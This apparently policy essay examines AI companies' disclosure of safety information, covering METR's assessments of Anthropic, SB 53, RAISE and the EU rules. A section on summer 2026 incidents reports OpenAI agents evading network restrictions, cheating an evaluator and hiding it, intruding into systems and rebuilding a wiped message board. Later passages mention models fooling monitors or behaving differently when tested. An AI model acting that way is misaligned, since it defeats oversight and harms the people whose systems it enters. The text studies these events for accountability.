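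A reader who assumed the worst consistent with Anthropic's statement would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under two, and would have been right about the estimate. Anthropic gave another clue in the autumn, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Yet METR's findings in November surprised many outsiders, much as the guessers in the laboratory were too lenient about hidden numbers.

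METR published its review almost twelve weeks after the risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so Anthropic's omission did not hide an immediate danger. METR was also less critical of this report than of the February one, which had relied on a weak staff survey. But Anthropic left out a doubt about whether it had reached its own warning line, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

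Anthropic has explained the redactions in METR's separate assessment of how fast the company's research was moving. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of British MPs, White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions on the company's behalf. She wrote that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made a similar case on X.

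### When companies shape the evidence

Companies can choose which results to publish, and they can also influence which results exist and whether people believe them. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall use the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice that can hide risks.

| What the company controls | A precedent | A possible equivalent in AI |
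|---|---|---|
| Generation: which research takes place | Tobacco companies paid for research into causes of lung cancer other than smoking | Avoiding a test that might show that a model has crossed a safety threshold |
| Visibility: who sees the results | DuPont knew in 1984 that the chemical PFOA had reached local drinking water; residents learned of it years later | Publishing a conclusion but keeping the doubts about it private |
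| Credibility: which evidence people trust | A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product" | Dismissing outside research because the researchers lacked data that the company had withheld |
| Acknowledgement: whether the company admits a risk | In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive | Defining a danger threshold so loosely that no result clearly crosses it |

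The drug industry provides the best measurements of selective publication. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared medical journals with the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 negative or doubtful trials, 22 never appeared, 11 were presented as positive, and only three were reported accurately. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Doctors could not hold the missing trials against the drugs because they did not know the trials existed. Turner and colleagues could count them because the regulator had a list, and nobody can check an AI company's system card this way without a list of the tests the company ran.

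A company has more reason to test its model if it can hide a bad result. In Dye's example, outsiders believe, on average, that a company that tests and can hide the result scored 58.6, but they assume only 41.4 for a company that has nothing to publish. That advantage would disappear if the company had to publish everything it found, or if people suing it could obtain the results, and a company that feared a bad result might then prefer not to test.

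This may be why Ezell and Bucknall's seven kinds of remedy include both requiring companies to carry out certain experiments and expanding legal privileges. Expanded privileges could let companies study a risk without producing evidence for a future lawsuit. That would encourage them to look for problems but could also make it easier to hide what they find. The other remedies include limits on confidentiality and risk assessments by outsiders.

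Anthropic's August report resembles the table's example of controlling visibility, but Anthropic behaved differently from the companies in the precedents. It gave the version containing its doubts to METR, which was free to criticise it. Although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, it let METR publish the comparison, which is how the public learned of the omission.

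### Good reasons for silence

Some secrets protect the public. If a company finds that its model can explain a new way to make a biological weapon, biosecurity officials need to know, but publishing the full details could help an attacker. Secrets that protect a company's commercial lead may also have some safety value. If publishing a research method lets rivals move faster, everyone has less time to prepare for more dangerous models.

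But firms may also stay silent for other reasons, such as the fear for their reputation that Smith and colleagues mention. A company hiding an embarrassing result can claim to be protecting a dangerous method. Outsiders who see neither cannot tell whether the claim is true, and the more plausible it is, the less they can infer from the company's silence.

The case for withholding information depends partly on what a rival or an attacker could do with it. A training method would be useful to rivals, so Anthropic has a strong case for redacting it. The admission that the speedup might exceed twofold would be much less useful to them, because the public report had already said that AI was making research significantly faster. The commercial argument is therefore a poor defence of leaving that admission out.

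A harder case is Anthropic's redaction of METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic's research. Rivals could use that analysis to decide where to spend their money, but outsiders need it to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of the analysis but accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, and he wants Congress to demand the full version.

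Anthropic could also show the material to a few people without publishing it. In a letter dated 4 December, White refused to give the MPs the unredacted report. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Sharing it would carry some risk of a leak, and the MPs could not repeat the evidence in public, but they could tell the public whether it supported METR's conclusions.

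## What must firms now tell governments and the public?

Several laws now require AI developers to disclose information they could once withhold. The European Union has had rules for the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). However, much of the newly disclosed information goes to officials who must keep it confidential.

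### California

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

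When one of these companies releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. A system card is enough for this. The duty does not apply while only staff use the model. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

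At the current pace of AI development, three months is a long time between summaries. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its system card came out. If filing dates are unrelated to release dates, a quarterly deadline has only a 46% chance of falling within a given six-week period, so the state would more often than not get its next scheduled summary after the system card was published.

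Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must report each year to the legislature and governor on incidents, in combined and anonymous form, but it need not include anything from the summaries.

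Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The descriptions are useful because outsiders who know that a finding exists can draw conclusions from its being left out. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a company can leave a doubt out of a summary without marking a redaction.

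The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic broke this rule by leaving out its uncertainty.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from the large developers. A company that has spent billions on training and sold very little would also have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Late amendments had made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

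### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's in important ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Unless the regulator agrees otherwise, they must also submit quarterly summaries on internal use, which the regulator may share with other government bodies.

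Large developers must also file a statement with New York disclosing who owns them. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Officials may therefore hear of a model before the company announces it, when outsiders have no way to establish that it exists. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

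Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model they put on the European market. The report must cover how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models, according to the code's text as quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has to show that it complies in some other way.

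| Law | What reaches the public | What stops at a regulator | Deadline for incidents | What companies may hold back from publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at release; combined information on incidents from 2027 | Incident reports; quarterly summaries on internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Trade secrets; material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | $1 million per violation |
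| RAISE, from January 2027 | The same, with information on incidents from 2028; list of companies that have filed ownership statements | The same, plus contact details | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code, in force | Summary of training content; shortened frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Notice of large models; full frameworks and model reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

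The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California.

### What companies have filed, and what they did not have to

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers confidentially submit incident reports and summaries about internal use of their models. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't use them to tell whether a company's internal models are becoming riskier. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether every company has filed.

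The first big test of the incident rules came in the summer of 2026. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions between May and July. The agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used to communicate, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

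California said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. An incident can therefore fall outside the law because it did little damage, even if it is an important warning about what AI agents will do.

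New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours might not have helped, because it starts only when a company has facts that point to an incident as the law defines it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state could pursue the matter because the incident was public, even though SB 53 did not require the company to report it.

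Outsiders have also used what the law requires firms to publish. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make both allegations without access to the company, by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it had published.

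The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, also pointed out "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company writes its own safety framework and then has to follow it. If it promises ten named tests and runs nine, it has broken the law, but it might still comply after running only three if it had promised just "appropriate testing". This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and Stelling and colleagues found that most of them were vague before the law took effect.

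### Does it help the public if the government knows?

When a company tells officials something in confidence, the officials know it and everyone else still has to guess. But people can learn something from what the officials then do.

Suppose the public thinks a new model is 80% likely to be safe. A regulator examines it in secret and would block 70% of unsafe models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. If the regulator lets the model through, the public can raise its estimate to 92%, even though nobody has published anything. If the regulator can't block models and says nothing, the estimate stays at 80%. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a release, so the public can infer very little from the office's inaction, whether the summary it received was worrying or reassuring.

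The federal government has acted more forcefully. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked.

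Without the terms, people can't draw the inference in the example above, because they don't know what officials test for or what would make officials object. If the tests cover only cyberattacks, a model that passes may still deceive its overseers. If officials sometimes block models for political reasons, a block is poor evidence of danger.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Companies could train their models to pass published test questions, and detailed results could help attackers. But which risks officials examine, how much risk they accept and who decides are policy questions that citizens can judge without inside information, as long as someone tells them what the policy is. Keeping the terms secret therefore stops the public from deliberating about the part of the subject it is best able to discuss.

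### The weaknesses in cryptography

A December 2026 disclosure divided public from private information more sensibly. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also stated that the public faced no immediate threat, that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and that both companies would switch to those standards by mid-2027.

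People could act on this. A hospital can start replacing old encryption without knowing how an attack works, but it would want to know which systems to replace first. That is hard to work out when nobody has named the algorithms. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people learned only from a report in the Financial Times that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

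The public also had some help from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency got its information from the US government and did not make the discovery independently, but it had experts who could have objected. Independent cryptographers could not test the claim that there was no immediate threat.

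It is less clear who should decide what happens next. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, though the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit when a weakness stays secret.

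In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If five other groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding the same weakness within a year, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them would find it. Stopping the research at two American companies would then mostly delay the people trying to repair the damage.

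If each group's chance were only 2%, the combined chance would be about 10%, and a pause might give everyone time to replace old systems. Goldwasser's case therefore depends on how close other groups are, which intelligence agencies and the companies know better than the public. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view. Even if she is right to oppose a pause, no one has to publish an attack before defenders are ready.

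### Proposals for models used inside companies

The legal gap is widest for models that companies use in their own research. Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for filling it. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" that shape the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. They also set out what a company should disclose, what might go wrong and how to limit the damage.

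| Subject | Example of what to disclose | Risk of publishing it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up | Publish after a short delay or in general terms |
| Use | How long models work without human steering | Rivals copy working methods; the company attracts criticism | Publish an outline and give regulators the details |
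| Safeguards | Whether models can fool the systems that monitor them | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn where the gaps are | Send the sensitive details through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids and who has access | The company looks careless | Let outsiders review the practices in confidence |

Companies would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. This would deal with the six-week problem, because starting to use a model like Mythos Preview internally would trigger a report. But it relies on companies to notice and admit that a change is significant.

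Charnock and colleagues would make the share of changes to a company's training systems that a human expert reviews one of the first items to report. Companies should also give the total number of changes, because a percentage alone could mislead. Suppose experts review 95% of 1,000 changes a month, leaving 50 unreviewed. If AI raises the number of changes to 8,000 and the published percentage stays the same, 400 go unreviewed.

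Of the four conditions, the proposal does most for reporting, because it replaces a vague duty to summarise "any assessment" with specific questions. It also improves presence by bringing the facts to regulators and, in outline, to the public. Independence would improve a little if companies published figures that people could interpret for themselves, instead of a single conclusion that everybody repeats. The proposal is weakest on checking. Charnock and colleagues concede that it is hard to confirm a report's accuracy without access to the models and the systems around them. They think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used to expose them, but this argument is less convincing for facts that never come out.

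The experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened after the summer's incidents want California to do more of the checking. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols, sometimes by working together. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the recommendations, which the state's Government Operations Agency made in November with advice from four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and disclose how far they had automated their research. The state could order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

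The last two powers would also make official silence more informative. If the state could shut a model down and chose not to, people would have some reason to think that officials were not alarmed, provided the state published the standard it was applying. But these powers are only recommendations, and the public would gain much less from them if the testers' findings were also kept confidential. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also calls for California to build its capacity for evaluation and to get enough information on serious incidents. It defends the existing law as a first step, because lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may act too late if they wait for evidence. A law that produces evidence eases that dilemma, but it helps public deliberation more if people outside government can also see the evidence.

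Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies report who made each important decision about a model, whether anyone challenged it beforehand, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary that doesn't name the people who objected. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check one. A company that builds a new model every ten weeks and needs four weeks to check it can keep up. If it builds one every three weeks, it has to check faster, wait, or skip some checks. An assembly could understand these two numbers without technical training and base a rule on them.

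### Could more disclosure do harm?

Disclosure might intensify the race between companies. If a developer reveals that it has moved most of its computing power to internal research, rivals may feel they have to follow. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures to regulators in confidence, and Rosenbacke and colleagues avoid the problem by asking companies to disclose decisions and procedures instead of abilities. Under either remedy, the public still wouldn't learn how fast AI is speeding up research, which it needs to know. But rivals already hear a good deal through gossip, and a rough figure would help them much less than the method behind it.

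The danger from attackers is a reason to withhold particular details. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behavior, which companies can usually describe safely, from the monitoring that catches misbehavior, where details could expose a gap. A company could publish how often its monitors missed planted violations without explaining how to evade them. Confidential filing is also risky, because a regulator that holds information on every company's weaknesses is an attractive target. California and New York require officials to restrict access to the summaries on internal use.

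A duty to disclose can also give companies a reason not to test. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a bad result, and disclosing that result would cost the company $100 million in lost business, so running the test has an expected cost of $10 million. If the company's framework promised the test, skipping it risks a fine of at most $1 million in California, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. In Europe, the fine could be large enough to make skipping the test more expensive than running it. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, even a one-in-fifty chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $12 million. The other remedy is to require independent tests, as the California recommendations would, so that companies can't choose to skip them.

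Finally, companies may comply by producing long reports that still omit important information. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages but left out the doubt that mattered most. Charnock and colleagues favour reports whose length depends on how much the risk has changed, so that a quarter without news needs only a short statement. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask that every answer include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop, which someone has used or tested. These requirements would make empty answers easy to recognise, but to detect false ones, somebody would still have to go into the company and measure the number again.

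## Can evaluators with inside access stand in for the public?

Shareholders rarely see the ledgers behind a company's accounts, but they can use the accounts because an auditor has examined them. Outside evaluators could do something similar for AI. Under structured access, a company gives chosen outsiders controlled access to its models, data, documents or staff without opening them to the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Citizens could then deliberate on those conclusions, provided they have good reason to believe them.

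### What each kind of access can check

Anyone with an account can query a released model and learn how it usually behaves, but querying is a poor way to find rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Pre-release testing has the same limit and usually a tight deadline, but the company can still act on the results. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to assess its ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

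METR could also read the model's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Reading this text helps testers tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. But the text may leave out part of what led to the answer, so some researchers also study the model's internal calculations.

Even outsiders who know the model well need documents to learn how the company monitors its own systems or whether a risk report matches the evidence behind it. METR used non-public material to catch the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February risk report. But evaluators catch wrong statements more easily than omissions. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

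Evaluators can also question the company. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Interviews let evaluators ask follow-up questions and compare what different employees say. Evaluators who work on site can also notice problems that nobody thought to ask about.

| Access | What it can help check | What can still mislead |
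|---|---|---|
| Querying a released model | Whether the model gives dangerous help when asked | Rare failures; stronger models that the company keeps to itself |
| Testing before release | Whether a new model has a dangerous ability | Too little time; a model that behaves differently in tests |
| Seeing reasoning or internals | Whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test | Reasoning that leaves out the real cause |
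| Reading documents | Whether a published summary matches the evidence behind it | The company's choice of documents |
| Interviewing staff | What internal figures mean, and whether staff agree about them | Loyalty, caution and honest mistakes |
| Working on site | Whether the company follows its own rules from day to day | Friendship with staff; fear of losing access |

### A pilot with four companies

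METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that combined several of these kinds of access. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they planned to release those models.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry as a whole.

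The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

METR stressed that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some redactions that METR did not mention removed interesting details that supported its main claims. Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information.

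METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this had influenced the pilot. Those relationships were one reason it offered the silent exit. METR also contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices give little reason to doubt those about the industry. They matter more to a citizen who wants to know which company is the most careless. The report was not meant to answer that, and if it doesn't criticize a particular company, that is only weak evidence that the company is careful.

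### What a silent exit hides

Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 companies, of which 20 are unsafe. It correctly flags 80% of the unsafe companies (16) and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones (eight). Half of the 24 flagged companies then leave before publication. On average, eight of those 12 are unsafe, so if people knew that a company had left, they should think it 67% likely to be unsafe.

Now suppose that another 100 companies never joined, and 20 of them are unsafe too. If the evaluator doesn't say who left, people see 112 companies without a report. Since 28 of these are unsafe, people should give each one a 25% chance of being unsafe, only slightly above the 20% they would give a company they knew nothing about.

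| What the public sees | Companies | Unsafe | Chance that one is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report with no flag | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| A report with a flag | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| A known departure | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| No report, with leavers and non-joiners mixed | 112 | 28 | 25% |

A flagged company can therefore reduce suspicion from 67% to 25% by leaving. If all 24 flagged companies left, suspicion of silent companies would rise only to 29%, so a flagged company would still be better off leaving. Every published report would then be favourable, and readers who did not know about the exit right might conclude that the whole industry was safe.

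One argument for silent exit is that it encourages companies to join. In the example, the public's average suspicion of the 100 companies that joined is 15% when leavers are anonymous and 20% when they are named. Anonymity also raises suspicion of companies that never joined from 20% to 25%, which gives them another reason to take part. If METR had insisted on naming any company that left, it might have had fewer than four companies to report on.

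Silence is stronger evidence that a company is unsafe when the industry is small. If only ten companies had stayed out, two of them unsafe, people should put the chance that a silent company is unsafe at 45%. But the list of four participants in METR's pilot does not show whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. An evaluator could fix this by naming the participants before the assessment begins. Anyone could then work out who had left, though some companies might refuse to join.

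### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

In a description that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it saw measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of the speedup from AI and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also reviewed data on staffing and AI use. According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it had to judge them from Anthropic's records.

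Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures its models' ability. Since October 2025, the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

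The interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the possible error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

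METR offers two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Inside access was most clearly useful in showing that the faster pace had lasted. Scores from newer, unreleased models made it less likely that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress had returned to its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that it was. Mowshowitz notes that the newer scores also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. METR knew when each of the unreleased models had become available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the released ones.

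The cause of the speedup is harder to establish. METR was confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much to credit AI.

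METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early "signs of life". Lorica emphasises that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence but not its main conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

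Cotra points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was now the main cause of faster progress. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence that progress has sped up, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the cause. This makes it hard to apply a rule that would slow research once AI itself had doubled the pace.

Outsiders can still test whether the conclusion is plausible. Cotra notes that models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the improvement and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

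She then assumes that researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so that quadrupling research work doubles the pace at which algorithms improve. AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double overall progress. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the required gain might be about tenfold. That is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in an informal poll.

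This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, by Anthropic's April estimates, a twelvefold gain would fall far short of doubling the pace. The redacted material on bottlenecks might help decide between the two models.

METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check halfway through the assessment. Even an evaluator with extensive access could therefore investigate only what the company agreed to. METR had not reached any conclusion about the computing split, so the cancellation does not show that the answer was embarrassing.

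### What a parliamentary committee could do with the full text

The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has been trying to see the missing evidence since 27 November, when its chair, Liam Byrne, first wrote to Anthropic. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused his request on 4 December but agreed that METR's findings were serious and that the committee was right to examine them.

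Byrne replied that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He wrote that his committee had a duty to scrutinise AI and needed evidence to judge the risks to the country. On 5 December, Anthropic still had six days to answer his request for a confidential copy, and it was not clear whether it would agree.

Members of Parliament could not repeat METR's analysis, but they could ask METR's staff in private which redacted findings had persuaded them and why some of the team disagreed. They could bring in a statistician or a researcher with no ties to either organisation. They could confirm or dispute METR's conclusion and tell the public whether any of the evidence was worrying enough to call for action. Unlike an evaluator, they also answer to voters, who can remove them.

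This would work only if the committee could keep secrets and the public trusted its members. Politicians may interpret evidence to suit their party, and nobody outside the committee could correct them. A cross-party committee offers some protection, especially if dissenting members can publish a separate statement.

Anthropic may also refuse. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but it has little power over material held by a company abroad. The US Congress is in a stronger position, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. It would be fairer to Anthropic if Congress subpoenaed every frontier developer, because Anthropic would then not be the only one risking a leak by letting an evaluator in.

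### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing so at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

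The terms give METR more freedom than it had before. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

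Earlier arrangements gave the company more control. For example, METR had agreed to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under the old terms, so Anthropic could have blocked it, even though METR published it a few days after the new terms became public. Anthropic suggested minor changes but redacted nothing.

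| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March | Withhold its own non-public facts; leave silently | Only redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
| Tests of Mythos 5.1 | Edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it | That Anthropic had this right |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | Veto or redact the review | That it made no redactions |
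| Assessment of research speed, August to October | Redact any non-public information | Whether important findings depended on redacted evidence |
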